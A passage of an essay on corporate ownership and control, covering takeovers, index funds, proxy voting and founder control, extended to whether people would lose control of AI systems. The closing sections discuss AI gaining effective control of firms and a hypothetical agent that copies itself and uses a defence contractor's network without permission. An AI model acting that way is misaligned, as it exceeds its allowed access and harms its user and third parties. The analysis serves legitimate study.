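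Shareholders in the targets usually did very well. Conoco's share price almost doubled during the battle for the oil company in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Mergers in 1981* (1982). It is harder to say whether the companies became more valuable or the money came from somebody else. The buyer's shareholders lose if it pays too much, and buying other companies is one way managers waste free cash flow. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988) that some of the gain came from employees, because new owners could break the old managers' informal promises. A later review of the evidence, *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, concluded that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". That seems too strong for the oil companies, but a high price for the target's shareholders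 does not prove that a takeover improved the business.

### Leveraged buyouts

A leveraged buyout combines all three devices. A small group of investors borrows most of the price of a company, buys all its shares and takes it off the stock exchange. Jensen wrote that these companies often had ten times as much debt as equity, and that top managers frequently received 15 to 20 per cent of the shares. In a $1.1 billion buyout with $1 billion of debt, managers need only $20 million to own a fifth of the equity. A $100 million rise in the company's value doubles the equity, and a fall of the same size makes it worthless. The investors sit on the board and watch the managers closely.

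Steven Kaplan found in *The Effects of Management Buyouts on Operating Performance and Value* (1989) that operating profits rose after early buyouts. But this success attracted more buyers, who bid up prices and borrowed more, and many later deals ended in default. The Canadian developer Robert Campeau bought Federated Department Stores for about $7.7 billion in 1988, and Federated was bankrupt within two years. Kaplan estimated in a 1994 study that the business had still become about $1.6 billion more valuable than it would otherwise have been, but the premium Campeau had paid the old shareholders was far larger than that gain.

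In 1989 Jensen predicted that companies like these would replace the large public corporation in much of the economy. That hasn't happened, although Ma and Shleifer report that buyouts reached $350 billion in 2019. A buyout reunites ownership and control, but it does so by paying the small shareholders to leave.

### Activist hedge funds

An activist hedge fund is a private investment fund that tries to change a company without buying all of it. It typically buys between 5 and 10 per cent of the shares, then presses the managers to sell a division, pay out cash or find a buyer for the whole company. If they refuse, it may nominate its own directors. In the takeover example, a 6 per cent stake would cost $360 million. If the fund's campaign raises the share price from $60 to $70, the fund makes $60 million, enough to justify spending $5 million on the campaign even though the other shareholders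 benefit without paying for it.

In *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008), Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas studied about 1,000 activist campaigns by hedge funds between 2001 and 2006. The funds got at least part of what they wanted in two thirds of cases. Around the time a campaign became public, the target's shares rose about 7 per cent more than expected from the market's movements, and they did not fall back over the next year.

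Critics replied that a year is too short, since a company can raise its share price now by cutting research it will need later. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang therefore followed about 2,000 campaigns for five years in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015) and found no sign that the early gains reversed. But deHaan, Larcker and McClure reported in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019) that the long-run gains came from the smallest fifth of companies, worth about $22 million on average, with no significant gain among the rest. Funds also tend to choose companies that are doing badly, and some of these would have recovered anyway.

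The evidence doesn't support the claim that activists regularly ruin companies, but it only weakly supports the claim that they improve large ones. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in *Investor Activism and Takeovers* (2009) that the high returns came largely from targets that another company later bought. If so, activism may have worked mainly by putting companies up for sale.

### Poison pills and staggered boards

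Managers set up defences against takeovers before bidders appeared. The lawyer Martin Lipton devised the poison pill in 1982, and the Delaware Supreme Court approved its use in *Moran v. Household International* three years later. A pill gives every shareholder except the bidder a right to buy new shares at a discount if anyone acquires more than a set percentage of the company. Suppose a bidder buys 20 million of a company's 100 million shares at $60, and the pill lets the holders of the other 80 million buy one new share each for $30. If they all do, the company has 180 million shares, and the bidder's stake falls from 20 to about 11 per cent. The company is now worth its original $6 billion plus $2.4 billion in new cash, or about $46.67 a share, so the bidder has lost about $267 million.

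Bidders therefore almost never trigger a pill. The board can cancel it for a buyer it likes, so a hostile bidder has to get shareholders to elect a new board that will cancel it. A staggered board makes this slow. If a company has nine directors and shareholders elect three each year, the bidder has to win two annual elections to get a majority, and keep its offer and financing in place in the meantime. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian studied hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000 and found that no bidder won control through elections against an effective staggered board. Such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent.

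These defences can protect shareholders as well as managers. A bidder might offer $65 a share for 51 per cent of the company and announce that once in control he will force out everyone else at $45. The average price of about $55 is less than the shares are worth today, but each shareholder may sell for fear of being left with $45. A board with a poison pill can refuse the offer on behalf of all shareholders.

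A board may also know that the price is too low. Air Products offered $70 a share for Airgas, a rival supplier of industrial gases, and in 2010 won three seats on its staggered board. The three new directors then agreed with the others that $70 was not enough. A Delaware judge let Airgas keep its poison pill in 2011, and in 2016 another company bought Airgas for $143 a share. Share prices had generally risen a good deal by then, but Airgas shareholders still did much better than if they had sold at $70. However, they had not been allowed to make that choice, and directors who only wanted to keep their jobs could have given the same reasons for refusing the offer.

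### When the share price is too high

All these devices rely on the share price. In 1978 Jensen wrote that no proposition in economics had more solid evidence behind it than the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the available information. The collapse of Enron, a Houston energy trading company, helped change his mind. *Brainstorm 2004 tutorial notes* (Ito, 2004), a rough record of a talk by Jensen, reports his view that Enron was worth about $30 billion when its shares were valued at $70 billion.

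An honest manager whose company's shares are overpriced has few good choices. The company can't earn enough to justify the price, and if he says so, his own shares and options lose most of their value. According to Drexel LeBow's *A Case for Integrity*, Jensen thought that any chief executive who told the board the share price should come down was likely to be fired. It is easier to make risky acquisitions with the overpriced shares, or to make profits look higher than they are. Enron's executives moved debts into separate entities, which kept them out of the company's main accounts, and the company went bankrupt in December 2001.

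In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), Jensen argued that overvaluation sets off pressures that almost inevitably destroy part or all of a company's real value, and he put the cost of the then-recent scandals at hundreds of billions of dollars. Share-based pay strengthened these pressures because it rewarded managers for keeping the price up. Takeovers could not help, because a bidder can profit by paying $80 for shares he can make worth $100, but not for shares worth only $30.

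Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2005) blame the technology bubble of the late 1990s and think the pay contracts may have done what existing shareholders wanted. In a bubble, a shareholder who plans to sell next year benefits from a manager who pushes the price up now, and whoever buys her shares takes the loss. This explains the incentives at Enron, but it is a weak excuse for the fraud, because executives who lie in the accounts mislead existing shareholders as well as buyers.

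### Does each problem need its own remedy?

Ma and Shleifer explain these changes of mind by arguing that each writer proposed a remedy for the problem that worried him most:

| Problem | Remedy | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Managers or controlling shareholders take the company's money | Law | Berle and Means (1932) |
| Managers spend it on their own comfort | Share ownership and incentive pay | Jensen and Meckling (1976) |
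| Managers make the company too large | Debt, payouts and takeovers | Jensen (1986) |

The remedies are not interchangeable. A modest shareholding can discourage managers from spending company money on wasteful perks, but not from stealing it. Debt doesn't prevent theft either if managers can move the company's assets out of its lenders' reach.

Ma and Shleifer infer that markets need legal protection first. Where the law is weak, controlling shareholders regularly take money from small ones, so few people buy small stakes and ownership stays concentrated. Once the law has made theft difficult, ownership can spread. The main problems then become too little effort by managers and excessive growth, which incentives and debt can reduce.

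This fits the international evidence, but the history of the United States makes it less clear that legal protection comes before dispersed ownership. AT&T already had hundreds of thousands of shareholders before Congress passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Ma and Shleifer could reply that state courts already gave American investors some protection, which Berle and Means praised but thought insufficient. Britain is harder to explain. Franks, Mayer and Rossi found in *Ownership: Evolution and Regulation* (2009) that ownership there dispersed early in the twentieth century, when small shareholders had little legal protection. Trust and reputation may sometimes substitute for legal protection for a while.

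### Protection without much power

Manne said the market for corporate control gave small shareholders both power and protection. It did give them some protection, because a manager who let the share price fall too far risked losing his job. But the power went mostly to raiders and buyout investors, who chose the new managers, to lenders, who set the conditions on loans, and to activist funds, which decided what changes to demand.

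Suppose that the bidder in the takeover example plans to close the company's main factory, and that most of the shareholders live nearby and would gladly give up $20 a share to keep it open. Each shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so if she refuses, she will probably lose $20 a share and the factory will close anyway. They may therefore all sell, and the bid will succeed even though most of them would have voted against it. The managers might have closed the factory themselves to keep the share price up, without asking the shareholders.

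Pay, debt and takeovers tie managers to the share price, which is a fair substitute for what shareholders want if they only want money. None of the three lets a company's many small owners choose what it does.

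## Did large investment funds give shareholders control again?

A takeover bidder has to buy scattered votes from their holders, but investment funds gathered them as a by-product of investing people's savings. A pension fund invests workers' contributions to pay their pensions later, and a mutual fund pools money from savers who each own part of whatever it buys. If 100,000 people each put $10,000 into a fund, it has $1 billion to invest, and one manager votes all the shares it buys. In the 1950s and 1960s, individuals owned most American shares directly. Cheffins reports that they owned 46 per cent by 2000 and 36 per cent by 2008.

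People have long expected these funds to restrain managers. In 1959 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called their growing holdings "the one looming threat" to managers' autonomy. But Berle wrote the same year that the funds did not want to use their votes, and that they sold their shares when they seriously disliked a company's management. Cheffins finds the same hope and disappointment in the 1970s and 1990s. In 1993 a trustee of four New York City pension funds said, "We own the American economy now." Five years later the law professor Bernard Black reported that even the most active institutions spent less than 0.005 per cent of their assets on governance, or 50 cents per $10,000.

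### Three firms with a quarter of the votes

The newest and largest voting blocks belong to index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies. It is very cheap to run because it doesn't try to pick good companies. Cheffins gives the yearly cost of Vanguard's main S&P 500 fund as 0.04 per cent, or $4 on $10,000 of savings, compared with 0.8 per cent, or $80, for the average fund that picks its shares.

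Three firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, dominate this business. Their combined stake in the median S&P 500 company rose from 7.1 per cent in 2000 to 21.9 per cent at the end of 2021, according to *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022). More recent figures are similar. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) puts their holding at roughly 20 per cent of the American stock market, and *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* (Davis, 2026) puts it at a quarter of the average American corporation.

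Their share of the votes is larger, because they nearly always vote and many other shareholders don't. Bebchuk and Hirst found that holders other than the three voted about 73 per cent of their shares between 2008 and 2017. If that still held in 2021, the three firms' share of the votes at the median company was

21.9 ÷ (21.9 + 0.73 × 78.1) ≈ 0.28, or about 28 per cent.

Bebchuk and Hirst's own table gives 27.5 per cent, although their introduction has 24.9.

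None of the three firms alone reaches Means's 20 per cent threshold for minority control, but together they pass it at most large companies. They sometimes disagree, though Bebchuk and Hirst say the firms' votes are significantly correlated. Their paper *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) projected that the three would cast about 34 per cent of S&P 500 votes in 2028 and 41 per cent in 2038. Barbara Novick, then BlackRock's vice chairman, objected that several of the largest fund managers of 2000 had since dropped out of the top ranks. Growth may also have slowed, since the three firms' median combined stake rose only from 21.5 to 21.9 per cent between 2019 and 2021.

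### One vote, from a saver to a company

Suppose a teacher has $10,000 in an S&P 500 index fund, and $100 of that is invested in the oil company ExxonMobil. In May 2026 Exxon asked its shareholders to approve moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where companies can now stop small shareholders from bringing certain lawsuits. The teacher owns part of the fund and the fund owns the shares, so the ballot goes to the fund. If BlackRock manages the fund, a BlackRock stewardship team uses the company's Benchmark Policies to decide how to vote on clients' behalf. The fund's directors or trustees then approve the votes.

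The team may also read the recommendation of a proxy adviser, a firm that studies companies' ballots and suggests how investors should vote. The two main advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, both opposed the move because it could erode shareholders' rights. The move passed anyway with 71.3 per cent of the votes, according to preliminary results in The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*. The teacher's $100 of shares counted for whichever side the fund manager chose, and nobody asked for her view.

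Investing through funds adds a second separation to the one that Berle and Means described. R Street Institute's *Fixing capitalism* calls it a separation of ownership from voting, in which employees of investment firms control the votes attached to shares bought with other people's money. A teacher who invests through a fund never receives the proxy form that a small shareholder in 1929 could at least throw away.

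### Do fund managers have a reason to use the votes?

The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon gave the most hopeful account in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (2013). They called the new arrangement "agency capitalism" because funds hold most shares as agents for savers. Small shareholders were rationally apathetic, but Gilson and Gordon thought funds were "rationally reticent", meaning unwilling to draw up a plan for a company but able to judge one that somebody else proposed. Activist hedge funds could supply the plans, and Gilson and Gordon thought this could work because the institutions that together had effective control of many large companies "could fit around a boardroom table".

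In 2021 Engine No. 1, a tiny investment firm, thought Exxon was adapting too slowly to climate risk and proposed its own candidates for the board. Davis recounts that three of them won seats with the support of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. But activist investors seldom take on companies of that size. Cheffins cites a count of 319 forceful campaigns in 2016, of which only 5 per cent were at companies worth more than $10 billion. He also points out that institutional investors in Britain were reluctant to intervene in the 1990s, even though the 25 largest typically held most of a public company's shares and faced fewer legal obstacles than American funds did.

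Bebchuk and Hirst attribute this reluctance to the fact that fund managers pay for stewardship, the work of monitoring companies and voting their shares, while clients receive most of the gains. If a manager's clients hold $1 billion of one company's shares, and a $500,000 campaign would raise the value of those shares by 1 per cent, the clients would gain $10 million. But at a fee of 0.04 per cent, the manager would collect only $4,000 more a year, so it has no financial reason to run the campaign.

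Defenders of the funds reply that stewardship can be cheap if a manager spreads it over thousands of companies. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon made a similar argument in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019), and added that index funds have to compete with other funds for savers' money. They are right about scale. If a manager with $5 trillion of shares adopts a general voting policy that raises their value by 0.1 per cent, its clients gain $5 billion and its own fees rise by $2 million a year, enough to pay for a small team. This may explain why funds write general policies on how boards should work but rarely study whether one carmaker should close a factory.

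The argument from competition is weaker. If Vanguard improves a company, BlackRock's index fund gains just as much because it owns the same shares. The improvement therefore gives savers no financial reason to choose Vanguard over BlackRock.

Fund managers may also have reasons not to offend companies. Bebchuk and Hirst mention that fund managers could lose business from corporate managers and face a political backlash against their power. Such a backlash has since occurred. Davis writes that Texas stopped investing state money with firms that it thought were boycotting fossil fuels, including BlackRock, and that it sued Vanguard and secured the firm's promise to remain passive.

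### How the funds have voted lately

In 2025 Vanguard voted for 8.6 per cent of the candidates that challengers put up for board seats at some 3,000 American companies, State Street for 11 per cent and BlackRock for 14 per cent, according to Goswami, citing the data firm Diligent. Morningstar found that the three firms' average support for proposals from other shareholders fell to 7.5 per cent, from about 9 per cent in the previous two years. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that investors in general gave management's own resolutions average support of 95.6 per cent, and that the ten largest fund managers supported management more than the next 40 did.

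These figures don't prove that the funds defer too much. A company facing a strong challenger often settles before the vote, so the remaining candidates may be weaker. Bebchuk and Hirst also argue that directors want large majorities and try to avoid open disagreement with big shareholders, so a fund can influence a company without voting against it. But the big index funds were unlikely to back an activist's campaign in 2025.

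### The problem of twelve

John Coates, a Harvard law professor, warned in *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I: The Problem of Twelve* (2018) that roughly twelve people might soon have practical power over most American public companies. He feared that the funds would use their votes too much, while Bebchuk and Hirst fear that they will use them too little.

Both views could be right, because a fund manager may spend almost nothing on checking whether a particular merger makes sense, yet change hundreds of boards by announcing a general policy. The three firms have publicised their success in pressing companies to appoint more diverse boards. They did this with votes attached to shares bought with savers' money, and some of those savers approve while others object.

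A fund's interests can also differ from those of a shareholder in one company. A person with shares in only one airline wants it to win passengers from its rivals. An index fund owns shares in all the listed airlines, so it may do better if none of them starts a price war. Some economists worry that such common ownership weakens competition across whole industries. Cheffins doubts that index funds contribute much to this, since executives who dominate an industry already have reasons to avoid competing hard. Even if he is right, savers still have to rely on the funds' restraint.

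### Advisers, AI and human review

By one count that Cheffins cites, public companies put about 250,000 resolutions a year to their shareholders. A team of 50 people who each spent 1,800 hours a year studying resolutions could give each one about 22 minutes. Fund managers therefore buy advice on how to vote. Banking Dive reports that ISS and Glass Lewis together had about 97 per cent of the market for this advice by 2024.

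How much power the advisers have is less certain. Novick cited evidence that a negative recommendation from ISS reduces support for executive pay by 25 per cent. But ISS presumably opposes the pay packages that shareholders already dislike, so its advice can't explain the whole drop. BlackRock also had an interest in drawing attention to the advisers' influence rather than its own. Bebchuk and Hirst think ISS influences a smaller share of votes than the three index managers hold. Exxon's move to Texas also passed easily against the advice of both advisers.

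In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that accused the two advisers of using their market share to advance "radical politically-motivated agendas" and told federal agencies to review the rules on proxy advice. The next month JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, cut ties with both and replaced them with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ, Fortune (2026) reported. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* describes a company memo saying that the system would cover every aspect of the voting process in the United States.

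Published accounts differ on how much of the work people still do. Fortune wrote that JPMorgan would rely solely on the AI-driven platform, but Private Banker International wrote that it would rely on its stewardship team as well as technology. The clearest description is in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* According to the article, the AI will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to the portfolio managers, who presumably keep the final decision. None of these accounts states what share of recommendations a person checks, how long a check takes or how often a manager overrules the system.

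Those numbers matter more than the formal right to overrule. If each meeting has ten ballot items, 3,000 meetings produce 30,000 recommendations. A portfolio manager with no other source of information will approve nearly all of them, much like the uninformed owner in Aghion and Tirole's model. Whoever chose the system's data and criteria will then have effective control. A low rate of overruling would not show this by itself, because most ballot items are routine and a careful person would usually agree with the recommendations. Decisions in contested elections and close merger votes would be better evidence. The change may well give JPMorgan more control over its votes than it had when it bought outside advice, but it gives savers no more control.

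### Can savers take the vote back?

Fund managers have begun to let some savers choose how their portion of a fund's shares is voted. In these programmes, usually called "voting choice", a saver picks from a short menu of policies, such as one that follows standard governance advice, one that gives more weight to environmental and social aims, or one based on religious guidelines. The manager votes according to the chosen policy, so the saver doesn't decide individual votes. Proxy advisers design most of the policies. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reports that only 2 per cent of eligible individual investors joined Vanguard's pilot.

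Large clients have shown more interest. By June 2022, institutions with $530 billion in BlackRock's index funds and accounts had joined its programme, representing about 11 per cent of the shares it managed in index form. A pension fund with $10 billion at stake has good reason to spend a week choosing a voting policy, but a person with $10,000 has as little reason to study the options as small shareholders had to read a proxy form.

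Giving every saver her own vote could strengthen a company's managers. Suppose a fund casts 10 per cent of the company's votes and opposes its board. If the fund hands those votes to its savers and only a quarter of them take part, three quarters of the votes go unused and the rest may split. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* also describes a way to keep the block together. A fund could invite about 150 of its investors to an assembly to discuss the ethical trade-offs and draft guidelines for the fund's manager, so the other investors would not have to do this work. Whether this gave savers control would depend largely on who chose the 150 and whether the manager could ignore their guidelines.

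### Exxon's standing instruction

Exxon found a different use for uncast votes. Individuals own nearly 40 per cent of its shares, compared with between 15 and 30 per cent at most similar companies, according to Winston & Strawn (2025). They voted only about a quarter of their shares at Exxon's 2025 meeting, leaving about 30 per cent of the company's shares unvoted. BCLP puts support for the board among individuals who do vote at 90 per cent over five years.

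In September 2025 Exxon began inviting its individual shareholders to give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. The instruction can cover every vote or exclude contested board elections and major deals such as mergers. Exxon sends a reminder each year, and shareholders can cancel or vote differently at any time. Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* explains that federal rules normally limit a proxy to one annual meeting, but SEC staff said they would not recommend action against the company. Exxon's managers can therefore keep using an old instruction until the shareholder cancels it, while the managers Means studied had to collect new proxy forms every year.

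By 1 March 2026 more than 100,000 people, together holding over 3 per cent of the shares, had enrolled, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). If all the other shares that normally vote, about 70 per cent of the total, still do so, the board's opponents need about 52 per cent of those other votes to win with 3 per cent enrolled. They would need about 71 per cent if all of the 30 per cent that normally do not vote were enrolled.

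Davis Polk, the law firm that helped design the programme, presents it as one more option alongside the funds' own voting choices. A shareholder who trusts the board and has no time to read the ballot may reasonably want it, but she is agreeing in advance to proposals that the board has not yet written. Exxon offers no standing instruction to follow anyone else's advice. New York City's comptroller, acting for the police pension fund, asked the company to add independent options, including one to vote against management. The proposal got 23.5 per cent of the votes in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). Enrolled shares would have counted against it, but there were far too few of them to decide the result.

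A Florida pension fund has also sued, arguing that the programme breaks state and federal law because it offers no option to vote against the board. In February 2026, the fund was still opposing Exxon's attempt to have the case dismissed. Other companies can copy the programme without asking the SEC for their own letter, according to GableGotwals (2025).

### Founders nobody can outvote

However large a fund's block, it can't remove a founder who holds most of the votes. Super-voting shares let a founder keep a majority after selling nearly all of the company. Suppose the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If he owns a fraction f of all the shares, he has a majority of the votes when

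10f > 1 − f, which means f > 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent.

A founder who has sold 90 per cent of the company still has 100 votes to the other owners' 90. Means would have called this control through a legal device. Davis notes that Mark Zuckerberg had 60 per cent of the votes when Facebook, now Meta, sold shares to the public in 2012, and that he still has a majority. BlackRock's 6.1 per cent stake in Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth about $130 billion but carries only 2.5 per cent of the votes.

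SpaceX went further when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Under its charter, only a majority of the votes attached to Class B shares can remove Elon Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, so he could stay even if every other investor wanted him to leave. The company's market value was $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

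When investors buy such shares directly, they know the terms and can offer a lower price, like the outside investors in Jensen and Meckling's model. Many early shareholders of Google and Facebook have also done extremely well. But index funds have to buy whatever joins the index. Davis says that index providers rushed to add SpaceX, so tens of millions of savers will soon own part of it. Their funds can't vote Musk out, and the fund managers can't sell the shares just because they have lost confidence in him.

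Davis argues that incentive pay, disclosure and the other restraints on managers work only if somebody can remove a chief executive who fails. That claim is too strong when the problem is greed, which the law and a founder's own stake can still limit. It is much more convincing when the problem is bad judgement, because a founder who sincerely believes in a disastrous plan will risk his own money on it as well as everybody else's.

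Founder control is still unusual among American companies. Cheffins cites a 2016 study of 1,500 American companies, which found that only 7 per cent had a controlling shareholder and 78 had several classes of shares. But some of the largest companies now have a controlling shareholder, and Davis reports that almost half of the technology companies that have gone public since 2020 gave some shares extra votes.

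### When do pooled votes help savers?

A fund can serve its savers well when nearly all of them want the same thing and it costs little to provide. Hardly anyone wants a rule that lets directors keep their seats with a single vote in an unopposed election. Cheffins thinks even a small stewardship team can oppose such rules at every company in which its fund owns shares, which millions of separate shareholders could never have organised. The same is true of obvious self-dealing. Savers also get the low fees and the returns whether or not anyone uses their votes well.

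When savers disagree, the fund manager has to choose for them. A teacher may think that Exxon should move faster on climate change while a retired engineer in the same fund disagrees, and no vote can represent both. If the manager follows a policy that most of its savers would support, it is still acting as their agent. If it votes to please companies whose business it wants, or to avoid a dispute with the state of Texas, their pooled savings have created a large block of votes that serves somebody else's interests.

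Savers' influence over how a fund manager votes depends on how easily they can replace the manager. A saver who dislikes how BlackRock votes can move her money to Vanguard, but her new fund will own much the same companies. In 2025, Vanguard backed even fewer of the people who challenged company boards than BlackRock did.

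## Would people who own or direct AI systems lose control in the same way?

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ only recommends how to vote at companies that people run. AI systems may eventually run companies, do much of a government's work, and act for individuals who give them instructions. People would still have formal authority in all three cases, but it would take different forms, and they could lose control to different parties.

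### Shareholders, citizens and users

| | AI-run firm | Government that relies on AI | Personal AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Shareholders | Citizens | Individual users |
| Agents | The board, and the AI systems that make operating decisions | Politicians, officials and the AI systems they use | The AI agent that each user instructs |
| Formal right | To elect a board that can replace the AI or close the firm | To elect the politicians in charge | To give instructions, and to stop or change the agent |
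| Who might have effective control | Directors, a founder, the AI's supplier, or the AI itself | Senior officials, suppliers, or the AI itself | The company that trains and hosts the agent, or the agent itself |

Suppose an AI system runs the carmaker that may close a factory. The system compares the sites and proposes a closure, which the board can still refuse. If the directors chose the system's aims and regularly send back plans they dislike, they have effective control, and the shareholders have about as little as before. If the directors approve nearly everything because they can't judge the alternatives, control has probably passed to the system's supplier or to the system itself. One way to tell which is to ask who could change the decision. The supplier has control if it could save the factory by altering a setting, and the system has control if nobody in a position to intervene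 could get a different result.

People can also lose control without anyone gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that AI far less capable than superintelligence could cause this through disruption alone. For example, the purchasing systems of several carmakers might react to one another's orders and cause a steel shortage that none of the companies wanted.

Citizens have one vote each and can't sell it when they dislike a policy. Leaving the country is much harder than selling a share, so citizens have more at stake than most shareholders, but each still has very little chance of changing the result of a vote. If a government used AI to assess benefit claims, the minister in charge might know little about how the system reached its decisions, and the voters who elected her would know less.

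Unlike a shareholder, a user is her agent's only principal, so she can overrule it without persuading half a million other people. But she may not know when she should. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an app speed up a slow home internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies, and the user turns down an offer to see the technical details. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission.

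Users also have no vote on how a developer trains the model behind their agents, even if millions of them rely on it. Their right to use an agent may also be uncertain. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that existing law does not directly settle whether an account holder may choose an automated agent to exercise rights she already has. For instance, a customer may be free to cancel a subscription herself while the seller blocks her agent from doing it.

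### From managers to AI systems

The argument that people would lose control of AI much as shareholders lost control of companies has four premises:

1. Formal authority over the AI systems is spread over many people.
2. Each of these people has little reason, or little ability, to find out what the systems are doing.
3. Whoever or whatever runs the systems knows more than they do and acts faster.
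4. Boards, courts, markets, elections and other checks do not close this gap.

If all four are true, people keep their formal authority but effective control moves elsewhere.

The premises already describe many large companies reasonably well, but AI managers could greatly widen the gap between managers and investors. They might be more intelligent than investors, process far more information and coordinate better with one another than human executives do. They might also work in new industries that investors understand poorly.

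Kulveit and colleagues think people might let this happen because companies that insist on strict human oversight could lose business to those that don't. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. They also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour even if they tried, because it would be too fast, large and complex.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument goes further than the corporate one because it also covers implicit influence. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because institutions need their work and spending. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. AT&T's shareholders may have had little say, but the company still needed telephone operators and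 paying customers. If AI replaces most workers, and people have less to spend as a result, both kinds of influence could shrink together.

Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, explicitly links AI-run companies to Berle and Means's separation of ownership and control. She finds the same separation in the English East India Company, whose 1657 charter required a permanent fund of capital. Stockholders could no longer countermand the directors' decisions about that capital. Watson thinks corporations are already almost automated, because directors have to serve the company's capital whatever their own values are. Putting AI in the boardroom may therefore be "no more than a final small step".

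Arbel and his co-authors apply part of the corporate argument to AI, citing Jensen and Meckling on the cost of monitoring an agent. Kulveit and colleagues base their economic argument on competition and the falling need for human workers, rather than on scattered shareholders.

Watson is right that most shareholders would notice little difference if an AI board replaced a human one, but the change may not be small for everyone else. A human board needs thousands of people to carry out its decisions, and some of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI board with an AI workforce would not face this restraint unless somebody built it in.

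### Could owners instruct the AI directly?

The first premise does not hold for a founder who owns all of an AI-run firm, since he has no other shareholders to persuade. AI might even let him keep control that he would otherwise have had to give managers. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that owners delegate decisions because they cannot foresee events. If an owner tells a manager to buy raw materials at a fixed price, the company misses the saving when the market price falls. A machine could continuously work out the best decision under the owners' rules, so they would have less need to give anyone discretion. In the extreme case, fiduciary duties would matter less, and so would the law's role in separating ownership from control.

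This could be an advantage for a sole owner who knows what she wants. It would help a million shareholders much less, because they would still have to agree on the rules. Suppose they tell the machine to earn as much as possible while keeping the yearly risk of bankruptcy below a set limit. The carmaker closes its factory if the limit is 1 per cent but keeps it open if the limit is 3 per cent. Hardly any shareholders have a considered view on which limit is right, so whoever drafts the rule effectively decides the factory's future.

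Owners might reasonably leave such details to others and keep control of the company's general direction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A shareholder may have no say over which factory closes but still share control over whether the company puts profit first. A good test is whether the company would change course if its shareholders changed their minds. If most of them decided to accept lower profits to keep the factory open, and the company closed it anyway, they did not control its general direction either.

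### An assistant that reads the accounts

AI could also weaken the second premise by making information very cheap. The shareholder with $10,000 in a company had no reason to spend a weekend on a vote when the work was worth about ten cents to her. If an AI assistant can read the accounts and compare the candidates for two cents, the work is worth doing. Her assistant could also find other shareholders who agree with her and help them nominate a director. If that became normal, rational apathy would explain much less of shareholders' loss of control than it did in 1932.

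But the assistant is an agent too, and it knows more about the company than she does. She can't check its advice without doing the work she wanted to avoid. A second assistant could check the first, but it may run on the same model or make the same mistakes. Suppose half of a company's votes follow assistants built on one developer's model, and the other half divide evenly. If a flaw in the model shifts the assistants' advice from an even split to 60 to 40 in the managers' favour, the managers get 55 per cent of the total vote. The developer would then have more influence over the result than almost any shareholder.

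Using an imperfect assistant can still be better than signing the proxy form unread. Competition between developers may also help, if people can tell good advice from bad. The best evidence on how people use AI advice gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. An automated tool rated each conversation for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not really her own, or act against her values.

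Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Still, if a service handled 100 million conversations a week, a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases a week. The risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's messages word for word. A few later regretted it and said the messages had not sounded like them.

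The researchers also looked at conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe risks became more common, especially after May 2025, though the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for the argument from competition, because a developer that gives people what they like in the moment may gain customers by giving worse advice.

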